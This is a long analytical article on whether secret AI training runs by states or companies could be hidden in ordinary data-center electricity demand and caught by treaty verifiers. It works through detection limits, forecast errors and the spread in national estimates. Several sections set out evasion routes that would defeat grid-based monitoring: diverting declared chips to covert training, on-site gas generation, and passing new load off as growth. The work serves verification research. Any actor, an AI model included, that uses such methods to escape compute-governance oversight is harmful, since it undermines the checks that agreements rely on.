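# Covert AI training hidden within commercial data-center electricity demand

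## What does it mean to hide AI training in ordinary data-center demand?

Covert AI training means secretly training an AI model when an agreement forbids the training or requires the developer to report it. The agreement could be a treaty between states or a company's commitment to a regulator. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips and months of electricity, so several groups of researchers have proposed monitoring electricity use to check compliance. But data centers already use a great deal of electricity for ordinary commercial computing, and a secret run may add only a little to that demand. It may even add almost nothing, because the operator can use chips that would have been running anyway.

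No treaty that limits AI training is in force. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing), though they concede that the political will for such a ban does not yet exist. Governments are discussing milder measures. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), but their wider dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The "Manchester Compact" that Britain proposed on 30 November for its G20 presidency has four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office,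 *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), none of which limits training.

### Chips, power and energy

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training creates or changes those numbers. Computers run data through the model, measure how far the output is from what it should have been, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests, as a chatbot does, without changing the numbers. Both kinds of work run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts usually measure a mixed stock of them in H100-equivalents, each with the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100. For the most part, the accelerators that serve a chatbot can also train a model, which is much of the reason training can be hidden in ordinary data-center demand.

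Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total it draws over a period, measured at national scale in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is one million megawatt-hours. A covert run on 100,000 H100-class accelerators that draws about 130 MW for 100 days (2,400 hours) would use about 312,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.31 TWh.

The distinction between power and energy matters for anyone looking for the run. An operator could use half as many chips for twice as long, which would draw 65 MW instead of 130 MW but use the same 0.31 TWh. Annual statistics also average the 100-day run over 365 days, which reduces 130 MW to 36 MW.

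Some of the electricity that enters a data center never reaches a computer. Cooling takes a share, and the equipment that converts and distributes the power loses a little more as heat. Engineers divide the total power of the site by the power that reaches the computing equipment, and call the result power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.3, a site drawing 130 MW would deliver 100 MW to its computers and spend 30 MW on everything else. A meter at the site boundary records only the sum. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, write this in its simplest form:

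P_fac(t) = P₀ + P_AI(t)

Here P_fac is the power of the whole facility at time t, P₀ is a fixed overhead, and P_AI is the additional power drawn by the AI work. Treating the overhead as fixed introduces little error over the five-minute periods studied. The error would be larger over a season, because cooling uses more power in hot weather, so a site's total can rise without any additional computation.

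### Three ways to run secret training

Arms-control researchers call the two sides of such an agreement the prover and the verifier. The prover is the data center's operator, which has to show that it is keeping the agreement, and the verifier is the outside party that checks. A declared facility is a data center whose existence and stated use the operator has reported to the verifier.

An operator who wants to train in secret can build a new site and tell nobody. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) uses the term "dark compute" for such undeclared facilities and examines whether a state could put one on the seabed. A new site adds electricity demand wherever it is built. In the running example, the grid must supply 130 MW to a place where it supplied little or nothing before, unless the operator generates the power on site.

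The operator can instead add secret chips to a declared facility that has enough space, cooling and grid capacity. Suppose a facility that normally draws 400 MW draws about 530 MW with the secret chips running. This approach avoids constructing a building that could reveal the project, and the operator can pass off the increase as ordinary growth, but the utility can still measure it. Both the new site and the extra chips create added load, meaning demand that would not exist without the covert run.

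The remaining option is to run the covert training without buying or building anything. The operator stops the declared work on 100,000 of the declared facility's accelerators and starts the covert run on them. The facility still draws roughly the same 400 MW as before. This is diverted load, which is electricity that the facility would have used anyway but that now powers the covert run.

Switching chips from other work to secret training leaves a site's electricity use only roughly unchanged, because training and inference load a chip differently. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues built, a facility running inference draws less power on average than the same facility running training. Any part of a secret run that uses previously idle chips adds to the site's consumption, even without new hardware. Diversion in the strict sense displaces work the chips were already doing, so customers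 wait longer or a declared research project stalls. Those losses may leave traces in sales figures or in what staff remember, but much less in the monthly electricity total.

### Why electricity looked like good evidence

Electricity is useful to a verifier because computing at this scale requires it and utilities already measure it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW around the clock. It says such a customer stands out in utility records because its load is high, continuous and flat, whereas most commercial buildings use far more electricity by day than by night. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also have high, continuous and flat loads.

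An early statement of the idea appears in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, August 2024), a survey of ten verification methods with a short passage on "energy monitoring". It suggests that a verifier could obtain grid data by espionage or place devices that measure activity on the grid. With a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center, the verifier could estimate the number of operations performed there and judge whether the facility was larger than the agreement allowed. As a precedent, the paper cites economics researchers who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration where the two did not match. It also lists ways around the method, such as masking a data center's energy use or putting the data center inside a power plant.

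Converting a site's energy use into a number of operations mainly shows how much computing the site does, and reveals little about what kind. A kilowatt-hour used for training looks the same on the bill as one used to answer customers' questions, so if the site is declared and of permitted size, a verifier learns nothing new from finding that it is busy. Wasil and colleagues recognized at least part of this problem, warning that coarse measurements might catch only large violations and that smaller violations or unauthorized training runs might need more precise energy monitoring. They noted this limit of grid data early in the discussion, but the passage did not specify what the more precise methods would be.

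Later proposals mostly use grid-level monitoring to find buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found power-consumption monitoring in five of them, always as a means of detecting hidden capacity. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can learn about another's activities in broad terms without its consent, including its investment in power infrastructure, but it needs the other's cooperation to learn reliably and in detail what its computers are doing. They judged that rules on data-center computation were not verifiable with the means of 2025, but might become verifiable after five years of serious effort.

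### Finding data centers and accounting for their use

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of where diversion fits among a verifier's tasks. They argue that a verifier must check that the computing a party has declared follows the rules, and must also establish that the party has not left out any large-scale computing. They divide the second task into two goals. Goal 2.A is to account for the use of data centers the verifier already knows about. Goal 2.B is to make sure that nobody has hidden clusters of AI chips, either at standalone sites or inside known data centers.

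A secret new site and a secret hall of extra chips both fall under 2.B, and both add load. Diverting chips falls under 2.A, but the classification can depend on what the operator declares, even though the electricity use is the same. If the operator leaves the hours out of its declaration, the violation is an unreported use. If it claims that the chips were serving customers, the declaration itself is false, and Baker and colleagues place checking for false declarations under a separate goal, 1.A.

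Under their framework, a gap at 2.A would be serious even if everything else worked well, because a party set on cheating will look for the goal where discovery is least likely. The chance of catching it is therefore close to the chance at the weakest point, though not exactly the same, since a violator could also assemble a training run from small violations of several kinds. If satellites and grid records made a secret 130 MW site nearly impossible to hide, but there was no other monitoring of how declared facilities were used, a violator would do better to train in a declared facility.

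Koopmanschap and Barten rank the difficulties in the opposite order. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, and they consider known sites easier to police. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because they assume that inspectors at known sites have physical access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic inside the facility, with complete shutdown as a last resort. If the verifier has only the grid operator's records, known sites become harder to police than hidden sites are to find. A new site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to conceal, as they say themselves, but a diverted run of the same size would take place at a site the verifier has already checked.

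Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than electricity because power has so many other uses that tracking it would be more intrusive. This is a good argument against auditing a whole country's electricity to find AI, but a weaker one against metering the power supply of a single AI data center. Baker and colleagues themselves include power meters among the sensors that a verifier could install inside known sites.

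### Noise, false alarms and detection limits

Any search for a hidden load in electricity data is a statistical test. Suppose a landlord pays the electricity bill for a rented house that uses an average of 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. Even when nothing suspicious is happening, usage varies with the weather, visitors and holidays. If the standard deviation is 40 kWh, about two months in three fall within 40 kWh of the average. This ordinary variation, together with any error in the meter, is the noise floor. A secret second refrigerator using 30 kWh a month is below it, so a landlord looking at one month's bill can't reliably tell the refrigerator from a cold spell.

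If the landlord complains whenever a month's bill exceeds 393 kWh, an innocent tenant will be accused about one month in a hundred, assuming that the variation follows a bell curve. The rate at which innocent tenants are accused is called the false-alarm rate. The same rule would detect the refrigerator in only about six months out of a hundred, but it would detect a secret heater using 160 kWh a month in about 95. The landlord's detection limit is therefore about 160 kWh a month, the smallest hidden load that the rule detects with 95% probability at a 1% false-alarm rate.

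A detection limit means little without those two percentages. If the landlord will tolerate only one false accusation in a thousand months, the line has to move up, and the detection limit rises to about 190 kWh. Treaty verifiers would have even more reason to limit false accusations, since they would be testing many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If 1,000 operators were all keeping the agreement, a monthly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about ten false accusations every month.

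More data can lower the limit for the refrigerator and the heater, because a load that is there every month becomes easier to distinguish from variation that comes and goes. It does not help when a tenant turns down a heater the landlord knows about and uses the electricity saved to run a pottery kiln, because the total stays the same however precisely it is measured. Kimpson and colleagues designed their test for this situation. It compares a facility running its declared inference with the same facility running training instead, and looks for a difference in how the power rises and falls from second to second.

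## How large would a secret run be beside national data-center demand?

To find a secret run in national electricity figures, a verifier needs to know how much energy the run would use and how much data centers already use. A verifier can calculate the run's energy fairly closely from a few facts about the chips, but national data-center use is much harder to estimate. Published estimates for the same country and year can differ by hundreds of times the energy of the run.

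### The energy of one run

The energy of a training run is the number of chips, times the power each chip draws with its share of everything around it, times the duration:

E = N × p × t

The middle term needs the most care. The research institute Epoch AI worked it out for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. The other computing hardware, such as network switches, roughly doubles that (the institute uses a factor of 2.03), and cooling and power conversion add another fifth. The hardware also draws less than its maximum for much of a run, so the average is about three quarters of the peak. Multiplying these together gives

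p = 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 1.28 kW

At 1.28 kW each, 100,000 chips draw 128 MW, which rounds to the 130 MW of the running example. Other assumptions about overhead change this only a little. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates a power usage effectiveness of 1.145 for American sites serving AI equipment. At that value, the same chips would draw about 122 MW.

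The running example of 100,000 chips working for 100 days supplies 240 million H100-hours, almost the same as a real run, Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.31 TWh. Both estimates rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

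A violation of such a treaty could therefore be far smaller than the running example. A run on 5,000 H100s would draw 6.4 MW and use 0.015 TWh in 100 days. If the chips worked as efficiently as Grok 4's, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about four days, having used roughly 0.6 GWh.

Frontier runs, which train the most capable models, are probably now larger than Grok 4's, but developers publish little about them, so their size has to be estimated from the trend. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, found that the largest runs drew more than 100 MW, a figure growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, 100 MW would grow to about 290 MW in sixteen months, and a 100-day run at that power would use about 0.7 TWh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) likewise describes the power needed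 for a frontier run as roughly doubling each year.

The largest data center in Epoch AI's records, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon and Anthropic use, gives a rough ceiling for a run at one site. It has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts (GW, thousands of MW). A run that used the whole campus at three quarters of its power capacity for 100 days would consume 2 TWh.

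| Run, lasting 100 days | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 6.4 MW | 0.015 TWh |
| 100,000 H100s (the running example) | 130 MW | 0.31 TWh |
| Frontier run in late 2026, from the trend | about 290 MW | about 0.7 TWh |
| Whole of the largest known site | about 830 MW | about 2 TWh |

These figures each cover a single run, and developing a model normally takes many. Ostrovsky shows that OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each use less than a quarter of their research computing for final training runs. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. A covert developer that worked the same way would need more than 1.2 TWh to produce a model with a 0.31 TWh final run. It could need less if it copied methods that others had already tested.

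### Better chips need less electricity

The energy needed for a fixed amount of computation falls as chips improve. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of the leading AI chips rises by 40% a year, while a broader set of chips used for machine learning improves by 26%. At 40% a year, the running example would use

E(n) = 0.31 TWh ÷ 1.4ⁿ

on chips n years newer than the H100. That is 0.22 TWh for chips one year newer, 0.11 TWh for three years and 0.06 TWh for five. At the slower rate the five-year figure is 0.10 TWh.

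The power capacity needed per unit of computing power appears to have fallen across OpenAI's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the data centers OpenAI rents had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's computing power rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. That is about 2 kW of capacity per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 kW in 2025. Epoch calculated the chip numbers from the power capacity and the chips' specifications, so the improvement is an estimate based on the hardware OpenAI probably had.

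A covert project may not have the newest chips. If it has to use chips it set aside before an agreement took effect, its energy use per computation stays the same while everyone else's falls. Better training methods would still help it, since they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability.

### The covert project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The forecasting group AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much computing a state could hide. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

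In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project holds about 0.25% of the total. Roughly half of that total is used for AI research and development, so the covert researchers have about 1/200 of the computing power available to legal researchers.

If the 500,000 were actual H100s, they would draw 640 MW while training and use 5.6 TWh in a year. With chips as efficient as OpenAI's mix at the end of 2025, they would draw closer to 420 MW. In either case, the project's 0.25% of the world's AI computing capacity would use about 0.25% of the world's AI electricity, as long as its chips are about as efficient and as heavily used as everyone else's. With older chips, its share of the electricity would be larger.

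These figures are the group's tentative assumptions. Its model gives an 80% chance that a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal would acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly through the size of the data centers and chip companies' sales records, which leaves 1.5% untraced even in this optimistic account of enforcement.

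The running example of 100,000 H100-equivalents is of a similar relative size today. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 12 to 16 million of them were operating, so the example was 0.6% to 0.8% of the operating total. The total tripled in 2025. If it triples again in 2026, the example's share will fall to between 0.2% and 0.3% by the end of the year, close to the ratio in Plan A.

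### How much electricity data centers use

AI is only part of what data centers do, so a run's share of all data-center electricity is smaller still. The most widely used world total comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its *Energy demand from AI* put consumption at around 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, after five years of growth at 12% a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, reported that consumption rose 17% in 2025 to 485 TWh, with a 50% rise at sites that specialize in AI. It projected 950 TWh for 2030, while the agency's November World Energy Outlook has about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies.

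For the United States, the most detailed figures come from Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab). They estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. In their central case, consumption grows 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. It reaches 649 TWh in 2030.

Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) reports that China's "internet data services" customer category used 49.4 TWh of electricity in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. Doubling these figures gives about 99 TWh for 2026, with growth of about 30 TWh. The actual annual total will be higher if use keeps growing through the second half.

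An operator can pass off a new load as growth, so it is useful to compare the run with growth as well as with the total. In the Berkeley Lab figures, annual consumption in the United States rises by 68 TWh between 2025 and 2026, or about 0.19 TWh a day. The running example uses 0.31 TWh, which is less than two days of that growth. The run looks larger when measured by power because it uses all its energy in 100 days. Average data-center power in the United States is rising by about 21 MW a day, so while the run lasts, its 130 MW equals about six days of growth.

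| Data centers in | Annual use | Growth in a year | Run as share of annual use | Run's energy in days of growth | Run's power in days of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 485 TWh | 70 TWh | 0.06% | 1.6 | 6 |
| United States, 2026 | 302 TWh | 68 TWh | 0.10% | 1.7 | 6 |
| China, 2026 (official category, first half doubled) | 99 TWh | 30 TWh | 0.3% | 4 | 14 |

A run on 5,000 chips would match about seven hours of American growth in power. Even the larger run is tiny beside a country's whole electricity supply. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports that China used 10,400 TWh in 2025, 5% more than the year before. At that rate, China's demand grows by the energy used in the running example every five or six hours.

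A secret run meant to match an unrestrained frontier would become easier to see each year through 2030, because the power of frontier runs is growing much faster than total data-center demand. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest runs to draw between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. Over 100 days, such a run would use between 10 and 38 TWh, or roughly 1% to 4% of the IEA's projected world total for data centers. But a treaty with a fixed limit on computation forbids much smaller runs, and their share of demand would fall over time. On chips five years newer than the H100, the running example would use about 0.006% of the IEA's total for 2030, a tenth of its share in 2025.

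### Counting equipment

Researchers have to estimate the total electricity use of data centers in the United States because no national meter records it. One way is to count the equipment and work out how much electricity it should use. Smith and colleagues start with a market-research firm's figures for the servers and chips that manufacturers ship each year. To estimate how many are in operation, they assume a working life, which is five years for servers with AI accelerators. They estimate the average power of each type of server, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply by power usage effectiveness to include cooling and other overheads.

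The weakest inputs concern how hard the equipment works. The Berkeley Lab model calculates a server's average power as

average power = (busy power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

where utilization is the server's average workload as a fraction of the most it could do. Suppose a server with a rated maximum of 10 kW draws 8 kW when busy. If it idles at 20% of its rating and has a utilization of 20%, it averages 3.2 kW. If both percentages are 30%, the average is 4.5 kW, or 40% more from the same machine.

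Nobody outside the industry has good evidence for the percentages used for AI servers' idle power and utilization. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support an idle figure of 20%, and a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer agreed. Other experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power in commercial AI data centers could reach 50%, because operators keep servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly. Berkeley Lab's previous report assumed 40% utilization for AI servers doing inference. The new report uses much lower values, which reach 20% only in 2030, after several experts said that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and use them lightly the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues say they lack data to confirm this.

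When they raise both the idle figure and the inference utilization for 2030 from 20% to 30%, their estimate of national consumption rises from 649 to 782 TWh, with the same equipment installed. The 133 TWh difference is more than 400 times the energy of the running example.

The count of chips is uncertain too. Market analysts often estimate the number sold by dividing estimated revenue by an average price. Companies such as Google design custom accelerators for their own use and rarely disclose how many they install. There are no data on where these chips go, so the central case places all of them in the United States, although Google sells time on its chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan, among other places. Custom chips made up 27% of the roughly seven million accelerators shipped in 2024, or about 1.9 million. If one in twenty were abroad, the American count would be about 95,000 chips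 too high. That is almost as many as the running example uses, though many custom chips are less powerful than an H100.

Even estimates for past years change when their inputs are revised. Berkeley Lab's previous report, from December 2024, gave a range for consumption in 2024. The new estimate of 192 TWh falls at the low end of that range, mainly because of lower figures for chip shipments in 2023 and 2024 and new assumptions about inference.

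Assumptions differ more about the share of the electricity that goes to training, which is what a verifier would most like to know. Smith and colleagues assign about 35% of AI server power to training in 2024 and 20% by 2030, using figures from a market-research firm. Epoch AI, writing in 2025, split AI power about equally between training, experiments and inference. Many experiments are themselves small training runs, so the two accounts could differ by a factor of nearly two on the amount of ordinary training that a secret run could resemble.

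### Scaling up from known sites

The other common approach starts with the data centers that researchers can find and extrapolates from them. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) uses state-level data on the capacity of operating sites, construction in progress and announced plans. This avoids guessing where the chips went. But capacity is the power a site could draw, and converting it into annual energy requires another assumption about how much of that capacity the site uses on average.

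The conversion between grid-connection capacity and actual power draw is very rough. A data center may ask the utility for much more power than it needs, to allow for backup equipment and maintenance, and it fills with servers gradually after opening. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of their connection capacity on average, but note that this figure is poorly documented. Their figure of 302 TWh for 2026 corresponds to an average draw of about 34 GW, or about 69 GW of connections at 50% use. If the real average were 51%, the same connections would carry another 690 MW, enough for five runs of 130 MW.

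Forecasts made this way also depend on assumptions about which projects go ahead. In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario for 2030 includes most of the sites under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes all sites under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. The resulting range is roughly 380 to 790 TWh, which is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

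The two methods also treat on-site generation differently. A count of equipment includes all the electricity a server uses, whatever its source, while a count based on grid connections or utility sales leaves out whatever a site generates for itself. The example is modeled on xAI's Grok 4 training run, and Epoch AI notes that the company's Memphis data center seems to have relied mainly on mobile gas turbines during that run. A similar run could be almost entirely missing from the utility's figures.

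Some countries meter data-center consumption, so it doesn't have to be estimated. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports a metered total of 7,663 GWh for 2025, and the running example would be 4% of that.

### Estimates for the same country and year

Estimates of U.S. data-center electricity use agree best for 2024. EPRI gives a range of 177 to 192 TWh, and the Berkeley Lab figure is at the top of that range. The 15 TWh difference is small for this field, but it is still about 50 times the energy of the run.

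The estimates for 2025 are further apart. The Berkeley Lab growth rate gives 234 TWh. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports an estimate of 256 TWh from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. The highest figure, nearly 313 TWh, comes from the Energy Institute's annual review of world energy. *Data centers use more power in the US than in any other country* (McCarthy) describes this as almost 40% of the world total, which implies a world total of around 800 TWh, compared with the IEA's 485 TWh for the same year. Such a large gap in both the national and world figures suggests that the Energy Institute counts more kinds of facility as data centers. Berkeley Lab, for example, excludes cryptocurrency mining, which uses large buildings full of computers and a lot of power.

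China is the hardest case because estimates of its data-center demand are difficult to reconcile. Ye (2025) collected those then in circulation in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. A state newspaper report posted on the Chinese government's website gave 200 TWh for 2020, but more recent government figures gave 77 TWh for 2022. Consumption can't have fallen by more than half in two years while the industry was growing, so either the figures cover different things or at least one is wrong. The IEA estimated 100 TWh for 2024, while Goldman Sachs was using 200 TWh at the start of 2025.

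The official statistics for "internet data services" are lower than either. Xinhua puts the 2024 total at around 50 TWh, which is half the IEA's estimate, a quarter of Goldman Sachs's, and close to the 49.4 TWh for the first half of 2026 alone. The most likely explanation is that the statistics sort customers by industry, so they probably miss many data centers that belong to banks, telephone companies, manufacturers or government departments, whose electricity appears under the owner's main business. The think tank's figure for China, 74.4 TWh, is about what the official series implies for 2025. Other Chinese sources still use much higher numbers. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) cites an industry report that expects consumption to reach 774 TWh by 2030, nearly four times the present level, which implies about 200 TWh now.

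| Data centers in | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Difference | Difference as a multiple of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 177 TWh | 192 TWh | 15 TWh | about 50 |
| United States, 2025 | 234 TWh | 313 TWh | 79 TWh | about 250 |
| China, around 2024 | about 50 TWh | 200 TWh | 150 TWh | about 480 |
| World, 2025 | 485 TWh | about 800 TWh | about 300 TWh | about 1,000 |

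Forecasts can differ widely even when their methods are similar. In early 2025, the IEA projected that American data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, while Berkeley Lab projects 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and accelerators manufacturers will ship.

Yearly changes in demand can be easier to estimate than the totals in the table. Much of the disagreement is about what to include, and an organization that leaves out the same facilities every year can still track changes fairly well. Estimates of American growth in 2025 agree more closely than the totals. Berkeley Lab's figures imply an increase of about 42 TWh, and the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that American electricity demand rose by 2% and that data centers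 contributed around half of the increase, or about 40 TWh. But the two bodies use similar methods, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation, and rounding alone leaves room for a lot of hidden computing. Half of an increase reported as 2% could be about 30 to 50 TWh, and a difference of 20 TWh would cover more than 60 runs the size of Grok 4's.

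## How small an added load could grid data reveal?

Published estimates of national data-center demand are too rough to expose one secret run, but a verifier might get better data. Grid operators record regional demand every hour, utilities measure the flow through their substations, and every large customer has a billing meter. The closer the meter is to the site, the larger the share of its reading 130 MW would make up. The smallest load the verifier could find at each level depends on how well it can predict the reading without a secret run. This applies only to added load, since diverting chips from declared work leaves the total roughly unchanged.

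### The detection limit

Suppose the verifier predicts the demand on a meter and subtracts the prediction from the reading. If the operator is complying, the difference varies around zero with a standard deviation σ. Meter error contributes to σ, but most of it usually comes from prediction error. A hidden load of size L raises the difference by L and leaves σ unchanged.

The verifier raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold c. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires

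c = 2.33σ

A hidden load exactly as large as c would set off the alarm only half the time, because random error pushes the difference below the threshold as often as above it. For a 90% chance of detection, the load has to exceed c by another 1.28 standard deviations. The smallest load that the test can reliably find is therefore

L = (z_FA + z_MD) × σ = (2.33 + 1.28) × σ ≈ 3.6σ

where z_FA depends on the rate of false alarms the verifier will accept, and z_MD on the rate of missed detections.

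The multiplier has to rise if the verifier tests often or at many sites. A verifier that tested 1,000 sites every month and accepted one false accusation a year in total would need a threshold of about 3.8σ and could reliably find only loads above 5σ. Limits calculated at 3.6σ are therefore optimistic.

### A national total known to 5%

If a country's data centers use 200 TWh a year and the verifier can predict that total with a standard deviation of 5%, then σ is 10 TWh, which is an average power of 1.14 GW, and the detection limit is 4.1 GW. That limit is about 32 times the load in the running example, assuming the secret load runs all year. A 100-day run adds only 0.31 TWh to the annual total, and the limit in energy is 36 TWh, so the operator could complete about 115 such runs in a year before reaching it.

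Assuming an error of only 5% is optimistic for data centers, because the highest published estimate of their American electricity use in 2025 is a third above the lowest. An error of 5% would be respectable even for a whole country's demand, which utilities meter. *A Stability-Driven Framework for Long-Term Hourly Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2025) predicted Singapore's yearly total from five-year-old data, with errors of up to about 6%.

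If the relative error r stays the same, the detection limit grows in proportion to the total T:

L = 3.6 × r × T

With a relative error of 5%, the detection limit for American data centers would be 6.2 GW in 2026, when Berkeley Lab expects them to use 302 TWh, and 13.4 GW in 2030, when it expects them to use 649 TWh. Even if the forbidden run stayed the same size, the verifier would have to cut its relative error to about 1.5% to bring the 2030 limit down to the 4.1 GW of the 200 TWh country.

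A verifier could also compare the electricity that power plants send out with the electricity that utilities sell. A site that took power without a billing meter would widen the gap between the two. But American wires and transformers already lose about 5% of the supply as heat, or around 200 TWh a year, which is slightly more than all the country's data centers used in 2024. Most of this loss is not metered directly. Statisticians calculate it largely by subtraction, so the figure also includes theft, billing errors and mismatched reading dates. If the verifier could predict the loss rate to within a tenth of a percentage point of supply, σ would be about 4 TWh, or 470 MW, and the limit would be 1.7 GW. Even then, the comparison would not reveal an operator who pays for power like any other customer.

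### Random error, bias and growth

If a verifier averages n independent measurements, the random part of σ shrinks by the square root of n, so four measurements halve it. Bias is an error that goes the same way every time, and averaging leaves it untouched. With a random error s and a bias b,

σ = √(s²/n + b²)

Suppose the 10 TWh error in the national example combines a random error of 8 TWh with a bias of 6 TWh. Averaging four independent estimates reduces the random error to 4 TWh and the total to 7.2 TWh. More estimates can't bring the total below 6 TWh, so the detection limit can't fall below about 22 TWh, or 70 runs. Estimates built by counting equipment can easily be biased, because the same wrong guess about how much power an idle server draws goes into the figure every year.

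A constant bias cancels when the verifier compares one year with the next, but the verifier then has to know how much demand should have grown, and any error in that figure becomes part of σ. In *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, Walton (2026) reports that the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects American electricity use to rise 2% in 2026 and another 2% in 2027, with commercial customers accounting for most of the increase. If growth in one of those years were 2.5%, the extra half a percentage point would be about 20 TWh, enough for 65 runs.

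Forecasts of data-center load alone can be off by more than the power a training run would draw, even when they look only a few months ahead. *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026), from PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for much of the territory between New Jersey and Illinois, compares PJM's forecasts of large new loads with what utilities recorded at the July 2025 peak. In the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia's data-center industry, PJM's 2025 forecast was 4,970 MW and the actual load was 5,563 MW. The 593 MW error is more than four times the size of the running example. In American Electric Power's zone, the same forecast was only 35 MW too high. Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, attributes the difficulty partly to how fast new sites increase their power use after connecting, and to uncertainty about which projects are firm.

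PJM gets its recorded figures from the utilities, and those in several zones have supplied no history. It withholds the data for Baltimore because they would describe a single large customer. Such confidentiality rules are normal in the industry, but they remove the kind of record in which an outside verifier could see one added site.

### Hourly demand in a region

Regional demand is a better place to look than the national data-center total in one respect, because grid operators measure it and forecast it every day. Neither the measurement nor the forecast isolates data centers. The EIA publishes hourly demand for the American grid without dividing it among homes, factories and businesses, and its figures for each sector are monthly. Catalyst Cooperative's *core eia930 hourly operations* explains that each grid operator calculates hourly demand by subtracting the net flow to its neighbors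 from the metered output of the power plants in its area, so losses in the wires count as demand.

*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) provides the best evidence on σ at this level. It tested forecasts made at 10 a.m. for each hour of the following day. For PJM in 2019–2021, the typical error (root mean square) was 2.65 GW, compared with average demand of 89.2 GW over the whole dataset. The corresponding detection limit is 9.6 GW, or 74 runs of 130 MW. In New England, where demand averaged 14.6 GW, the typical error was 0.338 GW, so the limit is 1.2 GW, or about nine runs. These forecasts were more accurate than those from all ten other methods in the comparison, and they used the next day's actual temperatures, which a real forecaster would not have.

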